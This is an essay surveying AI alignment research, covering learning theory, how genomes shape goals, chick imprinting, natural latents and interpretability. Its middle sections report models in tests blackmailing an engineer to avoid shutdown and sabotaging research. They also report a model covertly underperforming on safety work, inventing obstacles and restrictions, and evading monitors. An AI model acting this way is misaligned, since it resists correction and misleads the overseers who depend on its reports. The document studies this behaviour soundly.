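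None of this is a theorem yet. It assumes that people have reasonably definite goals and that their behaviour reveals them. Kosoy defends the first assumption as a useful approximation, like the centre of mass of the sun. She once conjectured that two goals with the same optimal policy must be essentially the same, but this was false as she stated it. Changing the value that a goal gives to whatever would follow an action the agent never takes leaves the agent's behaviour the same. An amended version may still hold. In 2023 she was fairly optimistic that her agenda would lead to a solution, but much less sure that the solution would arrive in time.

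### High reward does not determine the goal

The same gap between behaviour and goals affects any guarantee about reward. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training, so no theorem about training reward could have distinguished the two goals.

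In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a more worrying possibility, which they named mesa-optimisation. Training might produce a model that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, and that goal could differ from the one the training rewarded. The usual example is evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants, yet people use contraception. Such a model might detect that it is in training and behave well until it has more freedom. Solomonoff's learner could have the same problem, since some of the programs it considers could contain agents with their own plans.

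A regret bound offers more protection here than an Occam bound. An agent that kept learning with regret of √T would eventually go for the coin, because it would keep losing reward by running past it. But this works only if the reward stays accurate after deployment and the agent's mistakes are reversible. A model that waits for a chance to seize control needs to succeed only once. Most regret bounds exclude this case by assuming that there are no traps, meaning mistakes the agent can't recover from.

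Practical learners also don't meet the assumptions of the theorems. Engineers train a language model and then largely freeze its weights, so it doesn't keep correcting itself as a regret bound requires. Its training examples aren't independent, and users ask about things they never covered. Kosoy told Petillo that nobody can even describe mathematically which class of real-world patterns deep networks can learn. She hopes that someone will eventually explain this and that the explanation will fit into her theory.

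### Does a compact theory of agency exist?

Kosoy's agenda assumes that there is a general theory of intelligence to find. In 2018 Richard Ngo named this attitude "realism about rationality" and explained why he doubted it. He compared momentum, which physicists can define in one equation and prove things about, with evolutionary fitness. Fitness is just as important in biology, but no one can calculate an animal's fitness from a few basic traits, because it depends on the animal's whole body and surroundings. Ngo suspected that intelligence is more like fitness, because human reasoning is messy and so are neural networks, the closest imitation of it so far.

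Kosoy replied with an argument from Occam's razor. We should expect a fairly simple theory of how planets form continents, because a general theory doesn't have to include the details that pick out one case. An equation for the coastline of Africa would have to include them, since Africa is one arbitrary continent among countless possible ones, so we shouldn't expect it to be simple. In the same way, a theory of minds in general could be simple however messy the human brain is, because the brain is an arbitrary point in the space of possible minds. She also thinks a simple theory has to exist because rationality is in some sense even more fundamental than physics, since it includes the rules by which people discover physics.

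The last step is the weakest. Ngo answered that using intelligence to understand physics doesn't make intelligence simple, just as mathematics can analyse noughts and crosses but is far more complicated than the game. The part about generality is more convincing, but we may learn little about any particular mind from a general theory. Ngo's example was an abstract theory of evolution, which can predict that species adapt faster when they reproduce sexually but won't help anyone build a better bird.

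Kosoy thought cryptography was a better comparison. People made codes for thousands of years without much theory, and the subject must have looked hopelessly messy. Today cryptographers can show that many systems are secure if a few well-studied conjectures are true. She also pointed out that engineers need theory most for failures too rare to find by testing, such as a car that occasionally explodes. This is a good reason to want a theory of AI, though not evidence that one exists. Cryptographers also had the advantage of being able to say exactly what an attacker must not be able to do.

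Another commenter doubted that better algorithms are simpler. The schoolbook way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps. A more complicated method takes about n^2.8, and the methods that take about n^2.4 are far more complicated still. Intelligence might be similar, with every improvement making the algorithm longer. Kosoy answered that there could still be a theory of how performance depends on an algorithm's length and running time. That seems right, but even with a theory of that trade-off, people would still have to analyse whichever long algorithm someone built.

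By 2020 Ngo had come to see the disagreement as mainly about the value of studying limiting cases. Theorists like to study perfect rationality, but he doubted that it reveals much about the AIs people worry about, just as biologists don't learn much from imagining a perfectly fit animal that lives forever and has infinitely many offspring. The recent results give each side some support. Kosoy and Pathak dropped the assumption of unlimited computing power and found a clean theory for a learner that can actually run, but small changes to the problem made it intractable.

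The genome bound adds little to Kosoy's argument, which concerns minds in general and would be equally strong if the human genome were a thousand times longer. But it does provide an example that her theorems lack, of at least one learner with a limited description and modest computing needs that copes well with the real world. The hardness results therefore can't apply to everything that matters. For Ngo, the bound limits how messy the innate part of human intelligence can be, but 33,000 pages of code could still be very messy.

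The genome's size does enter an Occam bound if we treat evolution as the learner and the genome as the model it has learned. If L is the 83 megabytes that selection preserves, and each of the roughly 100 billion human lives so far is one example, the formula gives a bound of about 5 percentage points on the gap between how often the genome's design failed in those lives and how often it would fail in new ones like them. This is only an illustration, because lives aren't independent examples and people don't all have the same genome. But it gives some support to Ngo's idea that a genomic bottleneck helps people handle new situations, since a longer genome would have a weaker guarantee. The guarantee still covers only lives like those of our ancestors, and it concerns whether the design works by evolution's standard, not which goals people end up with.

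## How can a short program set the goals of a mind whose concepts it cannot name in advance?

It is hard to write a goal into a learner, and Byrnes explains why with the example of an AI built to try to cure Alzheimer's disease. Before training, nothing in the program represents Alzheimer's. If training goes well, the learned model will contain a concept of the disease, stored in a pattern of weights that nobody can predict. Code that rewarded progress on Alzheimer's would have to read that pattern, but the programmers have to write the code before the pattern exists.

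The genome has the same limitation. Natural selection favours genes whose carriers leave descendants, but DNA can't directly build in a drive to have descendants, because people learn what a descendant is years after DNA has laid down the design of their brains. The genome has room for the phrase "have descendants", which takes 16 characters, and for millions more like it. But the phrase is useless to a brain that has not yet learned the concepts, and DNA can't specify which neurons will hold them once it has.

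### Turner's argument

In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Alex Turner based an argument about human nature on this difficulty. Turner is an alignment researcher who developed shard theory with Quintin Pope, an account of how learning and simple rewards produce human values. His argument has four steps.

1. People's concepts of death, family and status are probably in the cortex, which probably starts from random settings and learns from scratch.
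2. So DNA can't determine in advance which neurons will encode a given concept.
3. An innate circuit can detect a concept only if its wiring connects it to the neurons that encode the concept.
4. So DNA can't build a circuit that detects thoughts of death and responds with fear.

The same reasoning applies to many thoughts that people might expect evolution to have singled out, such as thoughts about seeking power, cheating on a partner or being of lower status than someone else. It also applies to biases. People often persist with a failing project because of what they have already spent on it, but Turner thinks no innate circuit detects money already spent. He concludes that the genome supplies fairly simple machinery, including the layout of the learning system, its reward signals and the settings of each brain region, and that values and biases develop from it.

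He makes an exception for the senses. Signals from the eye enter the brain at places that DNA can specify, so an innate circuit could detect something like a cute face and trigger a reward.

One objection to the second step is that concepts might form in predictable places. Nearly everyone's visual cortex has neurons that detect edges, and perhaps the concepts of shapes and then people form in reliable positions relative to those neurons. Turner answers that the brains of people born blind are organised very differently. A circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it in someone born blind, yet people born blind care about others. This is a good argument against a single circuit wired to a single place, but a weaker one against several overlapping circuits, some of which might depend on hearing or touch.

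Turner admits that evolution could have found some other way to detect thoughts about people. He first put the chance that the genome has access to several interesting mental events at 4 percent, raised it to 8 percent after talking to Richard Ngo, and later cut it to 3 percent, partly because of an old dispute about why chicks peck. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz had called pecking innate, but his critic Daniel Lehrman cited research that traced it to movements the chick makes inside the egg. This seems a weak reason to lower the estimate, because if every chick practises the same movements in the egg, evolved traits can depend on the result almost as if DNA had specified it.

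Turner sees three possibilities: the genome solved the problem in a way AI developers could copy, it solved the problem in a way they can't, or it doesn't refer to most learned concepts at all. He argues for the third and thinks it would be very useful to know if it is true. Most people care about other people, so if no innate circuit detects thoughts about people, a fairly simple learner can produce that concern without any reference to the concept.

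### A theory of agency, and the evidence from twins

Kosoy replied that a goal need not refer to particular neurons or sensations. If the simple theory of agency she hopes for exists, a short program could contain a general definition of, say, "another agent's goals" that applies to whatever the learner comes to believe.

She also objected that "directly specified" is too vague to argue about. A brain b depends on a genome g and an environment e, so we can write

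b = f(g, e)

and let h(b) be some property of the brain, such as loyalty to family. It then makes sense to ask how much h(b) varies when g changes and e stays the same, or the other way round. Kosoy's guess is that most of what matters depends on the genes, since people raised in very different places are broadly alike. Turner answered that learners can also converge. Almost any system that learns to see will develop edge detectors, without any instruction to build them.

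Kosoy is right that the original wording needed sharpening, but her theory of agency does not yet explain how a short program could find a concept whose location in the learned model it can't know in advance. Her definitions apply to hypotheses in a known mathematical language. A cortex that starts from random settings has no such language, so a circuit that applied the definitions would first need a way to decode that particular cortex's beliefs. The idea is more promising for AI because engineers could choose a learner whose hypotheses have a readable format, though nobody has built a capable one.

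The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2022), in *The heritability of human values*, attacked shard theory from a different direction. Behaviour geneticists find that differences in people's genes help to account for differences in every psychological trait they can measure reliably, and Miller argues that this includes values. Their classic method compares identical twins, who share nearly all their DNA, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the DNA that varies between people. A rough estimate of heritability is

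h² = 2 × (r_identical − r_fraternal)

where each r is the correlation between twins' scores. If identical twins' answers to a questionnaire about politics had a correlation of 0.6 and fraternal twins' answers a correlation of 0.4, then h² would be 0.4, and genetic differences would account for about 40 percent of the variation in answers.

This is strong evidence that genes influence values, but Turner's claim is about how they do so. Height is highly heritable, and tall people are more likely to play basketball, yet no gene refers to basketball. Similarly, genes that make someone anxious or curious could shift their politics without any circuit that detects political ideas. Heritability also measures only differences between people. If everyone feared death equally, there would be no variation to explain, so the heritability of that fear would be undefined and researchers could not use twin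 studies to learn where it comes from.

Miller has better examples in sex hormones and in schizophrenia, which often begins in early adulthood, when a person already has a full set of concepts. They show that genes continue to affect the brain long after learning starts. But a hormone can change how whole brain regions work without locating a concept.

A reader's comment on *The heritability of human values* suggested that the innate reward circuitry might take thousands of lines of pseudocode, while a full list of what an adult likes and wants might take millions or billions. At fifty characters a line, 4,000 lines is 200 kilobytes, which would fit easily in the genome, while a billion lines is 50 gigabytes, which would not. The guess is plausible, but it doesn't explain how the short program controls the long list.

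### Learning which concepts matter

Byrnes gives the most detailed answer. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which learns from scratch, and a steering subsystem, which is the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering subsystem has its own crude senses and innate reactions. It can't read the cortex's concepts, but it can send the cortex signals to learn from.

Byrnes illustrates this with an imaginary bird whose brainstem can recognise a good song but contains no instructions for singing one. The bird tries out sounds, its brainstem rewards the better ones, and the rest of its brain learns to sing well. The brainstem can train the bird this way without recognising the pattern of neurons that produces the song.

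Something similar can attach an innate reaction to a learned concept. Suppose one neuron in a fixed place has the job of predicting pain, and receives connections from thousands of neurons in the cortex. Its output is

v = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

where zᵢ is the activity of cortical neuron i and wᵢ is the strength of its connection. Whenever the steering subsystem reports how much pain actually occurred, s, each connection changes by

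Δwᵢ = η(s − v)zᵢ

where η is a learning rate. This is a textbook rule, far simpler than anything in a real brain. Now suppose that a child is stung by wasps several times, and that one cortical neuron happens to be active whenever the child sees a wasp or thinks of one. With η = 0.2 and s = 1 for each sting, v rises from 0 to 0.2 after the first sting and to

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

after the fifth. The thought of a wasp is now enough to activate the pain predictor, whose output can lead by a fixed route to a racing heart. DNA had to specify where the predictor is and where the pain signal comes from. It did not have to specify which neuron would stand for wasps.

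Turner's argument has a gap, because an innate circuit needs a fixed output but can learn its inputs. A reader of Turner's essay made a similar objection, that evolution tied the newer parts of the brain to older circuits through signals from the body. For example, merely imagining a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off an old fear reaction. Turner replied by asking for evidence that such links give the genome meaningful access to abstract concepts. The fear reaction shows that learned ideas can trigger innate responses, but not that natural selection can choose which abstract ideas will do so. The objection also doesn't refute Turner's broader conclusion that the innate machinery is fairly simple.

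The method also works only for goals that come with a signal the body can detect. The body can register sugar, injury or a baby's cry, but it cannot sense how many great-grandchildren a person has. Natural selection therefore favored stand-ins such as hunger, lust and affection for infants, which people can satisfy without having descendants.

### A chick and a red box

Soon after hatching, a chick or duckling becomes attached to a conspicuous moving object and follows it. Biologists call this filial imprinting, and they have studied it closely enough to separate the innate part from the learned part.

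The timing is largely innate. In the 1950s Eckhard Hess exposed ducklings to a moving decoy at different ages and found that imprinting was strongest 13 to 16 hours after hatching. Chicks also have an innate preference for certain objects. In 1985 Mark Johnson, Johan Bolhuis and Gabriel Horn showed dark-reared chicks either a rotating red box or a rotating stuffed jungle fowl, then let them choose between the two. Whichever object they had seen, chicks tested after 24 hours favoured the fowl more than chicks tested after two hours did. Later experiments found that the fowl's head and neck attracted them. The detector is crude, since a stuffed polecat attracted chicks about as well as a stuffed fowl.

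A chick has to learn what a particular hen looks like, however. This learning depends on a small region of the forebrain, in roughly the bird's counterpart to the cortex. Chicks with damage there largely lost the ability to prefer a red box they had trained on, but they still tended to prefer the fowl. This is close to what Byrnes's division would predict, since it puts simple detectors and learned concepts in different parts of the brain.

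The birds can learn surprisingly abstract relations. In 2016 Antone Martinho and Alex Kacelnik imprinted ducklings on a pair of objects that either matched or differed in shape or colour. They later offered the ducklings pairs of new objects, and about two thirds of those that chose followed the pair with the familiar relation. Duck DNA presumably doesn't encode a circuit specifically for following mismatched shapes.

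Imprinting therefore gives a bird a goal that its genome could not have described. The innate instruction amounts to "stay near whatever moves and has a head, if you meet it at the right age". If a chick could see a thousand different objects in its first days, singling one out would take only

log₂(1,000) ≈ 10 bits

whereas a usable description of one hen would take far more. The surroundings supply the rest of the information.

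This simple rule depends on a normal environment. Nearly every wild chick hatches under its mother, so the first suitable object it meets is the right one. Someone could prove a small theorem that a chick built this way becomes attached to its mother, provided that she is the only suitable object nearby at the right age. That condition failed for Lorenz's goslings, which followed Lorenz, and it fails for laboratory chicks that follow boxes. The rule works in these birds just as it does in wild chicks, but it attaches them to something that can't feed or protect them.

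AI training can go wrong in the same way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the agents that ran past the coin as a famous case of a system producing the right outputs for the wrong reasons.

### Developers can use words

AI developers have advantages that natural selection lacked. They know the learning algorithm in full and can examine a model after it has learned, although finding a concept among its weights is itself a research problem.

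Perhaps developers' biggest advantage over the genome is language. Once a model has learned to read, typing "Alzheimer's disease" activates whatever concept it has of the disease, so nobody has to know before training where that concept will be. Developers can also explain in ordinary English what they mean by honesty or harm, which DNA cannot do.

Referring to learned concepts is therefore much easier for a language model than for a genome. Getting the model's goals to attach to the right concept is harder, because a model can understand an instruction and still pursue something else. Three reports from 2026 show how far developers can get by training and testing alone.

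### Teaching a model the reasons

In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models working as agents sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this by giving Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training. They measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over the three kinds of test.

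| Extra training | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Examples of an AI resisting and discussing its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples of the correct behaviour alone did surprisingly little, even though they closely resembled the tests. The advice examples worked far better for the amount of data, although in them a person faces the dilemma and the AI only discusses it. Their success also depended on a rewriting step, in which Claude revised its draft answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and act. Without this step, misbehaviour was 19 percent, hardly better than with no extra training.

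Kutasov and colleagues take this as evidence that teaching a model why an action is right works better than showing it the action. That fits the results, but the rewriting may have improved the answers in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons.

They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave admirably. This cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Their explanation is that where safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text about how AIs behave, much of it science fiction. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) supports this with its finding that discussion of misaligned AIs in the original training data made models less aligned, while extra examples of AIs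 behaving well made them more aligned. Both effects persisted after further training.

In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This looks a lot like imprinting on the wrong object. Some of the model's good behaviour was apparently attached to a character called Claude and didn't fully extend to the same model under another name. Later models also gave different answers when researchers asked what "you" think than when they asked what Claude thinks.

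Training on close copies of the tests was inefficient, and it also made the test scores misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never committed blackmail on the blackmail test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not. Kutasov and colleagues say that even Opus 4.5's score of zero doesn't guarantee safety, and that they don't fully understand why their methods work.

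### Training that spreads too far or not far enough

By December, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with *Teaching Claude Why*, where the best training carried over to unfamiliar tests and the most obvious training didn't, but it suggests that such successes are not yet routine.

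The effects of training can also spread much further than anyone intended. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* contrasts two experiments. In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code, and it became nasty in general. It named Hitler as its favourite historical figure and suggested that a bored user try expired medicines. In August 2026 researchers at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. That model cheated readily on graded tasks but refused to help with terrorism as reliably as an ordinary Claude, unless the researchers presented the request as a graded task.

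In both cases the developers knew exactly what they had trained the model to do, but they couldn't have worked out from the training code whether it would learn "be bad", "write bad code" or "cheat when someone is grading". Each description fits its training examples, just as "follow the hen" and "follow the moving thing" both fit what a chick sees on its first day.

### A fault with no confirmed cause

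In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model was quietly doing worse work on AI safety research. Researchers had seen it abandon working solutions and report obstacles that didn't exist. To measure this, they built pairs of coding tasks. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, the code in each pair was technically identical, and only the names, comments and documentation differed, presenting the work as either safety or capabilities research. Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the work appeared to be about safety and 16 percent when it appeared to be about capabilities. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference.

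The researchers then removed some runs to see what accounted for the gap.

| Runs counted | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without stated decisions to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also without any expression of ethical doubt | 0.75 |

The gap was mostly in runs where Astra had expressed some ethical doubt in its written reasoning, often without saying there that it would hold anything back. This doesn't prove that the doubt caused the poor work, because the tasks that raise doubts may differ in other ways. But telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half, which also suggests that doubt played a part.

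*GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, collected the reactions. Marcus Williams wrote that there was no evidence of a strategy, and that the model may find such tasks dubious but not want to refuse openly. A lot of safety research involves tasks like training models to evade monitors, which looks harmful out of context. Neel Nanda answered that an aligned model would tell the user it didn't want to help. Nate Soares saw the episode as a sign that developers have no idea what is going on inside their models.

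Williams's explanation is the most likely, and it would make Astra another case of attachment to the wrong object. Training meant to stop the model from causing harm would have made it reluctant to do anything that resembles harm, including work to prevent harm. Nanda's point still holds, because an overcautious model that hides its caution can mislead researchers about which methods work.

OpenAI could investigate the gap in ways that no biologist could. It had grown from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning. According to IT之家, one automatic grader, in certain tests, scored quiet underperformance higher than an open refusal or a complete answer. One set of training examples also made models more likely to invent restrictions on what they were allowed to do. When researchers subtracted the weight changes caused by those examples, the gap disappeared. Yet neither the grader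 nor the examples accounted for the whole effect, and OpenAI didn't find the exact cause.

This counts against the hope that knowing the learner is enough. OpenAI had the code, the data and the finished weights of its own model, and a theory of the brain's learner would give people less. But researchers noticed the fault in their daily work, measured it, and found a change to the weights that removed it, all without a proof.

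Steering without proof works for faults that people can see. If a model commits no blackmail in 1,000 independent tests, developers can say with 95 percent confidence that its true rate is below about 0.3 percent, because the chance of a clean record at rate p is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5 percent at higher rates. That could still mean about 3,000 cases in a million similar situations. More clean tests would lower that limit, but only for situations like the ones tested. Testers also have to recognise bad behaviour, which OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to do with Astra. Lindsey expects reading a model's outputs and written reasoning to become less reliable as models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

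## Does learned content have a structure that a theory could use?

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is pessimistic about finding simple concepts inside a learned model. In *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), he calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and advises researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents. His evidence is the history of AI, such as the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 using massive search, while researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of chess fell behind. Much the same happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton concludes that people should build in only the methods that can find and capture the world's complexity, and let those methods learn the content.

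This fits the idea of a short learner very well, but it would be a problem for steering by proof, because a theorem about a model's goals has nothing simple to refer to if the content has no simple structure. However, Sutton's examples are about how to build capable programs. People who wrote chess knowledge by hand lost to people who didn't, but that doesn't show that nobody can read what the winning programs contain.

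### Ten million unlabelled entries

Byrnes has more specific doubts about reading a learned model. He imagines a future AI whose knowledge consists of 10 million entries and a billion links. One link might record that entry 1984357 implies entry 9238572 with a strength of 0.16, which means that a certain brand of tyre often comes with a certain style of hubcap. But the entries have no labels, so nobody knows that. A plan is a list of a few thousand entries, and Byrnes asks how anyone would find out whether a plan will kill 200 million people.

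The AI would also keep learning. Byrnes estimates that a person both consults and edits their picture of the world about five times a second, and he expects a human-speed AI to do the same. On a podcast described in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed similarly argue that an agent must keep updating its approximations because the world is so much more complex than the agent.

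Size may be the least of these problems. If labelling one entry took a minute, labelling 10 million would take one person about 80 working years, or a hundred people ten months. Continued learning is harder to deal with. If a single AI made five edits a second and each took a minute to check, 300 people would have to be checking edits at all times. Byrnes expects that a competitor who skipped the checks would win.

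A large body of knowledge can still be well organised. Nobody can memorise an encyclopedia, but anyone can look up malaria in one because the articles are in alphabetical order, and the article stays under M when the publisher revises it. For a theory of learned content, Sutton's claim that the complexity is arbitrary is therefore more worrying than his claim that there is a lot of it.

### Concepts that two minds must share

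John Wentworth thinks much of what minds learn isn't arbitrary. According to his natural abstraction hypothesis, different minds that learn about the same world will tend to arrive at the same concepts, because the world repeats certain information in many places. Byrnes objected that a theory of objects in three-dimensional space would be a poor starting point for defining honesty, or even daytime. Wentworth answered that his concepts don't have to be objects. Someone who measures bright light outside their house can be confident that it is also bright outside their office, and "daytime" names what all such measurements have in common.

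Wentworth and David Lorell proved a version of this in *Natural Latents* (2025). They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. A latent variable is something an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Alice wants a guarantee that the value of Bob's latent determines the value of hers, Λ. She doesn't know what latent Bob uses, only that it fully explains how X₁ and X₂ are related.

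Alice can have this guarantee if Λ meets two conditions. The first is called mediation:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Once she knows Λ, learning X₁ tells her nothing more about X₂. The other condition is redundancy:

H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0

where H(Λ | X) is how many bits of uncertainty about Λ remain for someone who knows X. She can therefore work out Λ from either part alone. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions natural.

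The temperature of a gas in a sealed container comes very close. Measuring any reasonably large chunk of the gas gives the temperature of the rest. And for someone who knows the temperature, the exact motions of the molecules in one chunk give almost no information about those in a distant chunk.

Many relationships have no natural latent. Suppose two newspapers each print yes or no every day, in equal proportions, and agree three days out of four. Alice might believe that both are reporting a hidden fact, which each gets right 85 percent of the time. Bob might believe that the second newspaper copies the first and gets it wrong a quarter of the time. They make the same predictions about what the newspapers will print, but no one could work out Alice's hidden fact from anything in Bob's explanation.

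In the proof, Bob's latent fully explains how X₁ and X₂ are related, so everything they have in common must pass through it. That includes Λ, because either part alone reveals Λ, so Bob's latent must reveal it too. The guarantee also requires this redundancy. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since it trivially explains the relationship, and then Alice's guarantee holds only if X₁ alone reveals Λ. The same goes for X₂.

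Real concepts meet the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell also proved that

H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

where Λ_A and Λ_B are Alice's and Bob's latents, ε_med is how far Bob's falls short of mediation and ε_red is how far Alice's falls short of redundancy, all in bits. They work through an example in which Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Any bias is equally likely. The two batches nearly always favour the same side, and knowing one leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other. The exact bias explains everything the batches have in common, so ε_med is zero. The theorem then guarantees that someone who thinks in terms of the exact bias can work out Carol's cruder concept, "favours heads", with at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

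The result partly answers Byrnes's worry about continued learning. Suppose Bob is an AI that reorganises all its knowledge overnight. Temperature is still a function of its latents as long as it makes the same predictions about the gas and still explains how the chunks are related.

But the theorem guarantees only that the function exists. If Bob represents the gas as a list of molecules and their speeds, that list determines the temperature, but people still have to find out how to calculate it from his weights. The theorem also assumes that people and the AI divide the world into the same parts and have the same expectations about them. This assumption fails for things the AI predicts much better than people do, though it may still hold for others. Nobody has shown that honesty or harm is a natural latent of anything.

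Wentworth does not need every human concept to be natural. He has suggested that corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, might be, and that this could make many other precise definitions unnecessary. He also expects that any new concepts an AI invents will be ones people could learn, just as someone from a desert can learn what snow is. Byrnes replied that understanding a new concept doesn't settle how much to care about it. If someone told him that they could make digital copies of minds, he would have to think hard about whether those copies' well-being mattered, and he would do it partly by noticing his own reactions.­

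### World models that people can read

Another way to deal with unlabelled entries is to avoid creating them. Thane Ruthenis, also an alignment researcher, has a plan for building a world model that people can read, so that nobody would have to decode one after training. One of Byrnes's readers made a similar proposal, to force an AI to store its knowledge in a fixed format, such as objects in three-dimensional space. Programmers could then refer to things directly. To define the efficiency of a solar panel, for example, they could find the panel in the model and calculate how much power it would produce in standard sunlight.

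The reader admitted that this precision is also a drawback. A model in this format would probably not count a digital mind as a person unless someone had programmed it to, and people may be unable to write down an exact definition of honesty. Sutton would also object that programs with built-in human concepts have usually lost to programs without them. A readable format that emerged from learning, as natural latents might, would avoid this objection.

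Another reader suggested keeping an AI's world model separate from the part that chooses actions, and running each plan forward in the model to see whether it kills anyone. Byrnes replied that his point about the 10 million entries still applied, because the simulation's outcome is also a list of entries that somebody has to interpret. If the model were readable, this objection would fail, but his point about speed would still hold, so checking would have to be automatic.

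### Do different learners reach the same concepts?

Wentworth and Lorell point to some evidence that concepts converge. Children can learn a new word from a handful of examples. If a word could refer to any of a million things, identifying the right one would take about 20 bits, and a few examples of someone pointing at a dog and saying "dog" would not normally be enough. So a child must already have most of the candidate concepts before hearing the word. Neural networks also seem to contain many concepts that people recognise. Engineers can often merge separately trained networks into one that works, and a 2024 study by Minyoung Huh and colleagues suggested that modern networks largely converge on common representations.

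None of this shows that the world causes the convergence. Children share almost the same genome, so their concepts could match because they learn in the same way. Language models train on much of the same human-written text, so they could pick up human concepts even if those concepts aren't natural in Wentworth's sense. A better test would use a capable learner that had never seen anything people wrote or chose.

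Researchers have also produced conflicting maps of what networks contain. A language model represents far more concepts than it has neurons, and researchers long believed that it does this through superposition, in which each neuron helps represent many unrelated concepts. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", while 1 and 3 together might mean "chair". Pairs alone would let 512 neurons represent about 130,000 concepts. To untangle the concepts, researchers trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe the first using a much longer list of features. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an Astral Codex Ten guide to the field, reports that teams mapping the same model got different results, and that a feature that seemed to mean "God" might turn out to respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text. These problems count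 against the maps more than against the models, but they left open whether the models had an orderly structure to map.

### Neurons with one main job

In 2026 several groups went back to studying individual neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's activity can be described about as sparsely with its neurons as with features from a sparse autoencoder. In October Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and argued that the field had misread its most famous evidence for superposition.

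That evidence included a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, it also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. The new description is fairly convincing because it covers pictures that "cats and cars" would have missed.

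Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to its architecture. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original, but he finds 99 to 100 percent of them easy to interpret in the new version. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and neurons in the smaller ones represented coarser concepts rather than mixtures of unrelated things. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger network has a neuron for each.

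Cammarata's main evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. It treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, calling each one a pole. About 90 percent of poles had one main job, another 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. He warns that these numbers depend on the cutoff below which activations are ignored and on what counts as one job. For example, he regards a neuron as having one job with offshoots even though it began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy" and finally responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

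People have compared the 90 percent with a project Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023, which could interpret only 1.7 percent of neurons. *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the debate, points out that the two figures aren't comparable. A fairer comparison uses the same model, GPT-2 XL, in which Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Sampling error could change that figure by about 4 points either way, but a stricter definition of "one meaning" could change it a lot more. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition is too loose and that several of his examples still mix separate meanings.

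Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, avoid some of this argument by looking at what a neuron does rather than what sets it off. In a transformer, each neuron adds

a × w

to the residual stream, the running list of numbers that the layers pass along and update. Here a is the neuron's activation, a single number that changes with the input, and w is a list of numbers that training has fixed. Shone and Dunlap, whose study Anthropic published, translated w into words with a tool called the J-lens, and tested their readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

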